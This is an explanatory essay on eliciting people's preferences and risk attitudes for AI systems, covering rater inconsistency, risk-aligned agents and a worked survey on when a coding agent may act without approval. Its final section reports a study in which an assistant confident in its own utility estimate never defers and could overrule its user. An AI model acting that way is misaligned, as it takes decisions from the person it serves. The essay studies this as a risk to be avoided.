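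Other explanations fit the greeting's different scores just as well. PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve 100 next to a broken reply and much less next to a warmer one. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have left it there. In either case, participants could still have had a settled view that the greeting was fine.

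A more direct way to find non-attitudes is to let people say that they have none. PRISM did this for some questions. After each conversation, people rated particular qualities of the answer they had liked best and could choose "N/A" if a quality was irrelevant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that in conversations on a topic of their choice, people chose "N/A" 21% of the time when asked whether the answer reflected their values. If they had been forced to give a number, at least some of them would presumably have given the kind of rating that worries Ghafouri and colleagues.

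### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

Because inconsistent ratings matter more if they change what a model learns, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent each PluriHarms rater was and compared the two halves of the group. The more consistent half rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

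This measure doesn't use repeated ratings. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings for random prompts}}$$

A value near 1 means that the ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of the person's ratings. Most people's averages were below 1, so their ratings were not arbitrary. But the prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

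Two invented raters show how this can mislead. They rank the prompts in the same order of severity, and each would repeat their own ratings exactly. The strict one gives 100 to the worst 60% of all 150 prompts and 0 to the rest, while the permissive one gives 100 only to the worst 20%. They then rate five fairly serious prompts from one theme.

| | Ratings within the theme | Variance within the theme | Expected variance for random prompts | Inconsistency |
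|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | about 2,400 | 0 |
| Permissive rater | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 3,000 | about 1,600 | 1.9 |

The strict rater looks perfectly consistent and the permissive one looks worse than random, although neither ever changes an answer. With milder prompts the pattern would reverse, so the result depends on which prompts the themes contain. PluriHarms raters who gave higher harm ratings on average tended to be less inconsistent, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that people who rate most of the serious prompts at the top of a bounded scale have little room to vary.

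The effects of filtering also seem smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the two halves differ by 13.2 points, dropping one of them moves the overall average by only about 6.6. To find the majority verdict on each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they split the raters at random, and with so many borderline prompts some probably would.

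They didn't retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. Filtering could make a model worse by removing people who distinguish carefully between mild and serious requests. Filtering a coding-agent survey could cause the same problem. Someone who refuses every risk on the list will give the same answers a month later, while someone whose limit falls in the middle of the list may change some answers. If the developer keeps only the most repeatable answers, the agent may end up more cautious than its users want.

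Screening people in advance wouldn't help much either. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. In the researchers' model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters. The Nottingham ranges also identified unstable questions much better than unstable people.

### Does the noise average out?

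Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rating errors lean towards permissiveness, so they don't cancel out across thousands of raters, although many AI researchers would expect them to. They also argue that the four categories need different treatment, because no statistical model of the noise, even one that gives each rater a different noise level, can recover an opinion that someone doesn't have.

The claim about permissiveness rests on the questionable measure of inconsistency, but the reactor prompts support the broader point. The average rating was 14.9 points higher for one wording than for the other. Collecting more ratings would only measure that gap more precisely, because averaging can remove people's random variation but not an effect of wording that pushes most of them the same way. The other two equivalent pairs support the opposite view, because their averages differed by about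 a point or less even though many individuals gave very different ratings. Three pairs are too few to say how common such wording effects are. In a follow-up survey, 15 people rated two pairs of differently worded prompts, and the wording had a statistically significant effect on one of them.

Inattention is a simpler explanation. PRISM took people 70 minutes on average, and everyone in PluriHarms rated 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistencies depend on wording and content, which they wouldn't expect from pure carelessness. But they don't give separate rates for the attentive raters, and someone who passes a check early may be tired by the hundredth prompt. Carelessness could also depend on content, since people may skim a greeting or a technical request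 and read a political answer closely. Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistencies, including the score of 91 that one person gave to a reply that only repeated their message.

Repeating a few questions would help to settle this at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two appearances and offering an "unsure" option that doesn't penalise raters for using it. Repetition would still miss some problems. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent ratings, but of something the developer didn't ask about.

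### What people say they want and what they reward

Some companies ask users what they want instead of inferring it from ratings. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the ratings 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 answers, looking only at differences between answers to the same message.

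They first measured each quality from the text itself, for example by counting phrases that express caution as a sign of safety. People who said that a quality mattered more to them did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with the matching feature (the average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08). The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure, people who prioritised a quality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.85 points and a standard error of 0.23. Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings therefore depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. The perceptions are averages over many raters, which makes them less noisy and may explain part of the difference.

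Length influenced ratings more than any other text feature, although nobody had asked participants about it. Answers that were one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points. People who had asked in their own words for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, whereas people's relative priorities among the listed qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. A developer might likewise learn more by asking users whether an agent may delete files without approval than by asking how important safety is to them. This is an extrapolation, because the study concerned the length of answers, not permission to take risks.

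Chen and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to 12 features, including length. They randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately for each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. On its own, this low correlation looks like strong evidence that people have no stable preferences about AI answers.

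However, when the researchers modeled the whole group together, they found stable differences between people for five of the features. For length, the typical difference between people was about three quarters as large as the average effect. The researchers then simulated people whose preferences differed by the estimated amounts and never changed. Estimates from the two halves of each simulated person's conversations had correlations of only 0.006 to 0.044. With a median of six conversations per person, the estimates would hardly agree even if everyone had stable preferences. When a developer sees a user's estimated preference jump from one week to the next, the cause may therefore be too little data rather than a change in what the user prefers.

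This also limits how well a system can adapt to one person. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information, written feedback from the person's other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11 points.

More data from each person may help. Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of a person's harm ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Some of this gain may come from learning how strict a person is overall, rather than which prompts they consider worse. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in PRISM, where estimates of each person's weights improved predictions of their scores but not of which answer they would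 prefer. For a coding agent, knowing that Amara is stricter than most users would help set a general limit but wouldn't show which actions she wants to approve herself.

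## Matching an AI agent to its user's attitude to risk

A developer could measure a user's attitude to risk and give the agent the same one, instead of inferring a limit from ratings. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether developers should do this and whether they could. Their proposal draws on philosophy and earlier experiments, and they did not test it on working agents. The work was a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

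They begin with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The popular restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds would send both to the popular restaurant, which is the wrong choice for Kate. Economists often build Kate's caution into her utilities rather than treating it as a separate attitude to risk, but either way the assistant needs information about it.

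### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as an assistant that writes emails in someone's name arguably should. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk, perhaps offering users a small menu. Retirement funds already work this way, and savers can pick a portfolio without answering questions about lotteries. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014 by the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

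Which model is better depends partly on whether people care about risk itself or only about results. Suppose a cautious saver learns that her adviser gambled her pension and won. If she was cautious only as a way to get money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having risks taken with her savings, she has lost something she values, even though she is richer. A programmer might similarly object to an agent that skipped every approval for a year, even if nothing went wrong.

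Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards designing agents as tools rather than as proxies for their users, because some users would want reckless agents, other people might bear the consequences, and developers share responsibility for what their agents do. Possible compromises include a proxy with limits on how reckless it can become, or a default that adjusts partway to the user's attitude to risk.

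The user must also have an attitude to risk for the proxy to copy. If Amara has no ranking for yearly risks between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, an agent that acts on a single limit in that range is deciding for her.

### Five ways to measure an attitude

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" | Says nothing about any particular risk |
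| Observed behaviour | An investment agent studies the user's past trades | Doesn't show why the user made them |
| Price list | A traveller compares a safe connection with a risky one whose odds improve row by row | Long, and the range of rows can affect the answer |
| Random lottery pairs | A sure $4 or an even chance of $10 or $1, then an unrelated pair | Each choice reveals little |
| Ordered lottery suggestions | "You win €100,000. How much would you invest in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve?" | Gives only a rough position on a scale |

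In the travel example, the safe connection takes 14 or 16 hours and the risky one 8 or 20, each with a 40% chance of the shorter time. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who dislikes risk will switch to the risky connection only when the chance of the shorter time is higher than 40%. In a widely used price list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safer option in four of the ten rows. Depending on the version, 56% to 81% of their participants took it in more than four.

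Random pairs are easier to explain but less informative. For someone whose utility is the square root of the money, an even chance of $10 or $1 is worth about $4.33. A person who takes the sure $4 must be more cautious than someone with that utility, but the choice doesn't show by how much. One answer to the investment question is enough to place a person on a scale. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so anyone who invests less than everything gives up expected money for safety.

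All three lottery formats have a problem with validity, because they may not measure what they are supposed to. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the payouts, and that larger stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Answers to a hypothetical question about a lost project may therefore overstate the risk users would accept.

Clatterbuck and colleagues put more trust in general self-reports. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general tendency to take them. Reports of smoking, traffic offences and similar behaviour also predicted choices in experiments with real payouts. Reports of specific past decisions are less reliable, because people forget the alternatives they had and remember surprising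 or bad experiences best.

How a developer measures a user's attitude to risk also affects how the agent learns it. A developer can turn a self-report into a written instruction such as "be risk averse", train an agent to imitate observed behaviour, or fit a reward model to lottery choices. Written instructions are the easiest option, but language models tend to apply them too broadly, which is a problem if the user is cautious about money but relaxed about travel.

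### Learning from what users approve

A record of the steps a user has approved seems an ideal source of data, because the choices are real and concern the agent itself. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out mathematically which decisions reveal a person's tradeoffs. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack, but the reasoning also applies to a programmer who blocks or allows an agent's steps.

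Suppose a step has probability $q$ of doing damage. Blocking a harmless step costs $c$ and allowing a damaging one costs $1-c$. On average, blocking costs $c(1-q)$ and allowing costs $(1-c)q$, so the programmer should block when

$$(1-c)\,q \ge c\,(1-q), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q \ge c$$

The probability at which the programmer starts blocking therefore reveals $c$. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the programmer treats damage as 999 times as bad as a needless interruption.

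Obvious cases don't help a developer estimate the threshold $c$, because everyone allows a harmless step and blocks a plainly destructive one, so a long record of routine approvals may be nearly useless. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/(p_c\,\epsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how common decisions near the threshold are. If borderline steps become ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many decisions.

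The calculation also assumes that the programmer and the developer both know how likely each step is to do damage. Otherwise, an approval could mean that the programmer tolerates risk, underestimates it or has stopped reading the requests. Laidlaw and Russell show that it is sometimes possible to infer the tradeoff even from people who ignore relevant information, but they still assume that each person has one fixed $c$. Amara has no such threshold, so an estimate of $c$ wouldn't describe her preferences, even if more observations made it more precise.

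### One person, several attitudes

If people have one attitude to risk, different methods of measuring it should give roughly similar results. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) compared three methods in *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes when Preferences are Imprecise*. Participants filled in price lists, ranked sets of lotteries, and divided a budget between payouts that depended on chance. Their answers varied considerably within each method and even more between methods. Simply changing how a table looked could shift the answers significantly.

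Different measures of a person's attitude to risk usually agree only weakly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined long-running surveys that used several hundred measures. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two self-ratings, 0.20 between two behavioural tasks (such as choices between lotteries), and around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds.

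A correlation of 0.1 is almost useless for matching an agent to one person's attitude to risk. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who rates themselves as more willing to take risks than the average user has about a 53% chance of also being above average in a lottery task, compared with 50% by chance. Such a low correlation also weakens the case for self-reports. Dohmen and colleagues may be right that self-reports predict real choices, but a statistically significant predictor can still be of little use for an individual.

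Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute such disagreement mainly to faults in the methods. Loomes and Pogrebna suggest instead that people's preferences are imprecise, so each procedure can influence the answer in its own way. A better question could fix a faulty method, but it couldn't reveal a precise limit that the user doesn't have.

The meta-analysis doesn't settle this. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, so random error doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. The measures may capture different things, such as attitudes and behaviour. But imprecise preferences could produce the same result if each procedure consistently steers people in its own direction.

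Loomes and Pogrebna also warn that consistency within one method can be misleading. People who are unsure may adopt a simple rule, such as always dividing the budget equally, and look consistent until they meet a task where the rule doesn't apply. Loomes and Pogrebna recommend a procedure that resembles the decision in question, and ideally several questions and at least two procedures. For a coding agent, a procedure like the real decision would ask about approvals and lost work instead of cash.

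### A personal setting or a default

A setting also has to remain suitable over time. Bagaïni and colleagues used data from 579,114 people who answered the same questions more than once, sometimes up to 20 years apart. They estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability is roughly the correlation we would expect between people's first and second answers if their attitudes had no time to change.

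| Kind of measure | Average reliability | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) | 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) | 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) | 0.33 (investment) |

Correlations between repeated answers fell further as more time passed between them, especially for the two kinds of self-report. The figures in the table are therefore close to a best case for a setting that an agent will keep for years.

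*Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) is more encouraging, reporting that two choice tasks were highly reliable and that individual characteristics were remarkably stable over time. Good design may explain part of the difference, since unmeasured features of the surveys accounted for 18.8% of the variation in Bagaïni and colleagues' repeat correlations.

These reliabilities show when a personal setting is better than a default. Suppose a score is a person's lasting attitude plus random error, and its reliability is $r$. If the agent uses the score unadjusted, its typical error is $\sqrt{(1-r)/r}$ times the error from giving everyone the population average. If the agent moves only a fraction $r$ of the way from the average to the score, its typical error is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times that error.

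| Compared with giving everyone the average | Taking the score at face value | Moving part of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural task ($r = 0.25$) | Error 73% larger | Error 13% smaller |
| Self-rating ($r = 0.61$) | Error 20% smaller | Error 38% smaller |

A developer who set each user's agent directly from one typical lottery-task score would do worse than one who ignored the scores. Averaging five sessions would raise the reliability from 0.25 to about 0.63 if the errors were independent, but few users would sit through five. Self-ratings do better by this calculation. However, a person's stable answer to a general question about risk may not reflect how much risk they want a coding agent to take.

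Default risk attitudes are easier to measure than individual ones. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* reports a laboratory experiment in which the group's results were remarkably stable but individuals' results were unstable. We would expect this if individual errors cancel out in the average. But a stable average can still be wrong, for instance if the first number in a survey pushes everyone's answers the same way.

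A developer who knows users' average attitude to risk still has to decide whether to build an agent around it. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, a driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also harms people, since clients of an overly cautious adviser miss chances of real gains. Anyone who counts those missed gains as less important than the harms of taking risks is already being risk-averse.

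Their objection is fair, but it has less force for a coding agent whose settings are easy to change. A user who finds the approvals tedious can turn them off after a day, but changing the default won't bring back a project the agent has already destroyed.

### Starting with five classes

Given the weaknesses of lottery questions, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest starting with the general question and sorting users into broad classes. They illustrate the idea with an agent that plans trips to the airport.

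| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely cautious | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More cautious than average | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average (the default) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | More willing than average | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely willing | 1 hour |

The agent can then adjust separately for each area of life. If a cautious user keeps booking tight connections, the agent learns to take more risk with travel but not with investments. This restriction is sensible because Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.5 between people's self-rated attitudes to risk in different areas. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that matching people to classes may work better than learning alone, but they don't test this with users.

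Broad classes don't remove the instability. If users' answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a reliability of 0.61 means that one person's two answers will typically differ by about 2 points without any real change in attitude, which is enough to move many people into another class.

A bigger problem is that the answer doesn't specify a level of risk. Somebody has to decide whether a 7 means arriving two hours early, or whether it lets a coding agent take a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so two developers could ask the same user the same question and build very different agents.

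Feedback may not correct a bad choice either. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome, an agent could tell the user how likely it had been, such as 20%, and ask whether they still want decisions like that. This could work for missed flights. But a user with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of losing a project will notice every approval request and almost never see a loss, so most feedback would push the agent to ask for approval less often. The developer would need to treat complaints about approval requests as evidence that the requests are annoying, not that the user accepts the risk.

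### When each answer selects the next question

Adaptive questioning is meant to find a person's attitude to risk with fewer questions, by using each answer to choose the next question. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a four-step version with automated financial advice in mind.

1. The program starts with a list of possible attitudes to risk, one of which it assumes is the person's true attitude.
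2. It presents options on which those attitudes would lead to different choices.
3. After each choice, it calculates each attitude's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one according to that attitude.
4. It gives less weight to attitudes with more regret and uses the new weights to design the next question.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the weights converge to the person's true attitude as the number of randomly designed questions grows. In simulations, they converged much faster when the questions were carefully designed. But the proof assumes that the person has a fixed attitude that determines their choices, and much of the evidence on imprecision calls that assumption into question.

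A simpler program shows what could go wrong. It searches for Amara's limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale after every answer. It first asks about 1 in 1,000, where she might give either answer.

| | If she first accepts | If she first refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 1 in 1,000: accepts | 1 in 1,000: refuses |
| Second question | 1 in 316: refuses | 1 in 3,162: accepts |
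| Third question | 1 in 562: refuses | 1 in 1,778: refuses |
| Her limit, according to the program | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 562 | Between 1 in 3,162 and 1 in 1,778 |

The two results don't overlap, although Amara's preferences are the same in both cases. Only the risk of 1 in 316 lies outside the range where she is unsure. After she accepts 1 in 1,000, the program never presents a smaller risk, so no later answer can reveal the problem, and more questions would only make the result look more precise.

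Cheng and colleagues' method lowers the weight of an attitude instead of ruling it out, which they note may protect against occasional poor choices. But a program that chooses questions to separate the currently likely attitudes is unlikely to test the others again, so an early answer could still have a lasting influence. Reducing the weights more slowly would help, but would require more questions.

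A developer can check for this by repeating the first question at the end and by starting different users at different risks. If the final limits depend on the starting point, they partly reflect the program's choice of questions. The program should also accept "not sure" as an answer and then look for both ends of the range, instead of continuing to halve it.

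## A worked interval survey on how much an AI agent may do unsupervised

Nobody has tested the survey below as a whole. Its steps come from the experiments described so far, which support some steps much better than others. The steps may also interfere with each other when one person goes through them all. A developer should treat the design as a draft for a pilot study.

### Six steps

1. Explain the agent and check that the respondent has understood. The description covers what the agent may do alone, what could go wrong, how likely that is in a year, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
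2. Let the respondent practise the answer format on an unrelated risk, such as cheaper postage with a higher chance of losing the parcel.
3. Show a list of yearly risks. For each one, the respondent is sure the agent should go ahead, sure it should ask first, or not sure.
4. Ask where they would switch if they had to choose.
5. Show them answers that conflict, mixed with some pairs that agree as a placebo. They can revise any answer, keep it, or change it to "not sure".
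6. Repeat some of the questions two to four weeks later, without showing the earlier answers.

The description in the first step needs to include details of the action, the agent and its setting as well as a probability. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permissions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. If the interval survey leaves out such details, one respondent may picture an agent working on a copy of the project while another pictures one with access to the only version.

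*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study that recruited 205 people and used vignettes, or short realistic cases, partly because agents can do things that users have never encountered. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers included data that the agent didn't need. A coding-agent survey could include a similar check by describing an agent that carries a risk but saves no time, since respondents who are sure that it should go ahead probably haven't read the description.

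The developer should randomize the ends of the list and the numbers in the practice question, since either could influence the answers. The developer should also keep everyone's first answers. The revised answers may be better instructions for a person's own agent, but people gave their first answers before seeing any hint in the survey that any answers should match. The first answers are also needed to work out later how much people's answers changed.

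### What one person's answers imply

Marta, an invented programmer, would save 8 hours a week, or 416 hours a year, if her agent acted alone instead of asking for approval. But the agent would then have a probability $p$ of destroying her project each year. She is sure it should act alone if $p$ is at most 1%, and sure it should ask first if $p$ is 5% or more. Between those values she is unsure, but if she had to choose, she would switch to having it ask first at 2%.

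Suppose that value is linear in hours, so that 416 hours are worth four times as much as 104. If losing the project is as bad as losing $L$ hours, Marta should let the agent go ahead when $416 > pL$. At a risk where she would switch,

$$L = \frac{416}{p}$$

| Marta's answer | Implied loss in hours | In working years of 2,080 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to accept up to 1% | 41,600 | 20 |
| Switches at 2% if forced | 20,800 | 10 |
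| Sure to refuse from 5% | 8,320 | 4 |

On this reading, Marta considers values of $L$ from 8,320 to 41,600 hours and is sure only when all of them favour the same choice. She can use the last column to check her answers. If she built the project alone in six months, even 8,320 hours, or four working years, is a lot. She may be counting angry customers and a lost job, or she may dislike the risk itself, but she may also have misjudged the percentages. The survey could show her these figures in step 5 and ask whether they look right.

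All three of Marta's answers are round numbers, so the limits are less exact than they look. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, analysed Americans' answers about their future income, Social Security benefits and investments. Many of their percentages were rough, including more than half of the answers of 50%. People don't take limits literally either. In an earlier study of household income that Gouret quotes, 200 people gave the lowest income they thought possible and were later asked the chance of earning less than that. Their median answer was 20%. If Marta's 1% could mean anything from 0.75% to 1.25%, the upper value of $L$ lies between 33,280 and 55,467 hours. A developer can check how exact her 1% is by asking her separately about 0.8% and 1.2%.

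### Applying the range to a second agent

A second agent would save Marta only 2 hours a week, or 104 hours a year. Dividing by the two ends of her range for $L$ gives limits of 104/41,600 = 0.25% and 104/8,320 = 1.25%.

| Yearly risk from the second agent | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Let it go ahead |
| 0.25% to 1.25% | Ask Marta, or use the safer default |
| Above 1.25% | Make it ask for approval |

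Suppose the risk is 0.4%. A developer who has only the forced answer calculates $104 - 0.004 \times 20{,}800$, a gain of about 21 hours a year, and lets the agent go ahead. With the whole range, the result could be anything from a gain of 71 hours to a loss of 62, so Marta's answers don't settle whether the agent should go ahead.

Asking Marta here means asking her once how the agent should behave. If the agent asked before every step, she would have the setting with approvals and lose the 104 hours.

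The developer won't know a new agent's risk exactly. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a version of the theory that allows several probabilities as well as several utility functions, and one option is preferred to another only if it is better under all of them. If the developer's estimates of the second agent's risk run from 0.2% to 0.4%, Marta's answers don't support going ahead, even though she would be sure about going ahead at 0.2%.

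### One loss and a band of doubt

Marta may also have given these answers because she has a single value for the project but can't tell whether a small net benefit is really a benefit. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) distinguish this limit of discernibility from having several utility functions, which they regard as proper incomparability.

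Let $B$ be the hours saved, so that the net benefit is $D = B - pL$. Marta is sure the agent should go ahead if $D$ is above some amount $t$, sure it should ask if $D$ is below $-t$, and not sure in between. Her two limits then give two equations:

$$416 - 0.01L = t, \qquad 416 - 0.05L = -t$$

Adding them gives $832 = 0.06L$, so $L$ is about 13,867 hours and $t$ about 277 hours.

Marta's forced answer counts against this model. She should switch at a risk of 3%, where the net benefit is zero, but she switched at 2%. She may lean towards caution when she has to commit, or her answer may be noisy. With several values of $L$, she could switch anywhere between 1% and 5%.

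The two models also give different results for the second agent at a risk of 2%. Under the first model, Marta is sure she would refuse it. Under the second, the net benefit is $104 - 277 = -173$ hours, which is within the band, so she is unsure. Her limits also depend on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Sure to accept the second agent | Sure to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Several values of $L$, value linear in hours | Up to 0.25% | From 1.25% |
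| Several values of $L$, value grows with the square root of hours | Up to 0.5% | From 2.5% |
| One value of $L$, band fixed at 277 hours | Never | From 2.75% |
| One value of $L$, band always two thirds of the hours saved | Up to 0.25% | From 1.25% |

With a fixed band, Marta would be unsure whether to accept 104 free hours a year from an agent with no risk, because 104 is less than 277. Hardly anyone would have this doubt, and the survey can check by including a risk of zero in the list. A band that grows with the stakes is more plausible and would fit the Nottingham lotteries, where people's ranges were wider when there was more to win or lose. For the second agent, this band gives the same limits as several values of $L$, so the developer wouldn't need to know which of these two models is right.

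The square-root assumption matters more in practice. If it holds, Marta is sure about the second agent at 0.4%, where the linear calculation left the choice open. The developer should ask her about both agents and use the calculation only for agents in between. If she answers 1% to 5% for both, none of the models in the table fits, and she probably isn't weighing the hours against the risk.

Ordinary reward learning also depends on assumptions about how people produce their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the quantity developers minimise when they fit a reward model isn't fully defined until they choose a model of how preferences lead to choices. Adding "not sure" to the possible answers doesn't remove this problem, because developers then have to model the doubt as well.

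### Telling doubt from noise

Marta's answers will also vary from day to day. Suppose that on each occasion she misjudges the net benefit by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ hours. Then

$$P(\text{sure yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D-t}{s}\right), \qquad P(\text{sure no}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-D-t}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. She is not sure the rest of the time. Here $t$ measures her doubt on any one day, while $s$ measures how much her judgement moves between days.

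A single answer can't separate the band from the noise. The next table compares two people who are considering the first agent and both have an $L$ of 13,867 hours. One has a wide band and little noise ($t = 277$, $s = 50$), and the other has a narrow band and a lot of noise ($t = 50$, $s = 200$). Each cell shows how often they would answer yes, not sure and no if asked many times.

| Yearly risk | Wide band, little noise | Narrow band, much noise |
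|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 87%, 8%, 5% |
| 2% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 67%, 16%, 17% |
| 3% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

At 3%, the first person says "not sure" every time, while the second is usually sure but often switches between yes and no. A developer who sees many jumps from a sure yes to a sure no should suspect noise. We would expect moves between "sure" and "not sure" near the edge of a wide band.

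Repeated lists show the difference even more directly if the same misjudgement affects every row Marta fills in that day. Her whole range then shifts up or down without getting wider. Suppose her range is 1% to 5% the first time and 1.5% to 5.5% three weeks later. It is 4 percentage points wide both times, so the estimate of $t$ stays the same, but its midpoint has moved by half a percentage point, or about 69 hours for an $L$ of 13,867. The difference between two random errors has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, so this pair gives an estimate of roughly 49 hours for $s$. An estimate from one pair is very poor, so in practice a developer would have to pool repeats from many people or questions.

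A shift over three weeks may also be a real change of mind, for example because a colleague lost some work in the meantime. To separate this from noise, the survey can repeat a few questions at the end of the first session too. If answers vary little within the session and much more over three weeks, people's views have probably changed.

### What forced answers teach an AI system

The noise can also come from the survey itself. Suppose Marta has two views of the loss, 8,320 hours and 41,600 hours, and blends them when she has to name one switching point:

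$$L = 8{,}320\,w + 41{,}600\,(1-w)$$

Her switch at 2% corresponds to a weight $w$ of 0.625 on the lower loss, but she has no reason to use exactly that weight every time. With a weight of 0.525 she would switch at 1.7%, and with 0.725 at 2.4%. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if a rational person has two utility functions and the weights on them vary a little from choice to choice, the forced choices look approximately like those of someone with one utility function and noisy judgement. The apparent noise is larger where the two functions disagree more.

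They then ask what an AI assistant should do with such data. In their model, the assistant learns a person's utilities from their choices and can then carry out a new action, leave things as they are, or defer to the person. Deferring is always best if the person is rational, the assistant is uncertain about their utilities, and asking has no downside. But if the assistant treats its estimate as exact and the person as noisy, deferring is never best, because by that estimate the person could only make the decision worse. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred.

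So forced choices could lead an assistant to overrule Marta on the questions where she has conflicting views. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and learning several utility functions from the answers. In a simulation, they recovered the shapes of two utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could keep more than one option. The simulated person had two functions and followed the assumed rule without error. Real people's answers will be less consistent, and developers won't know how many functions to look for.

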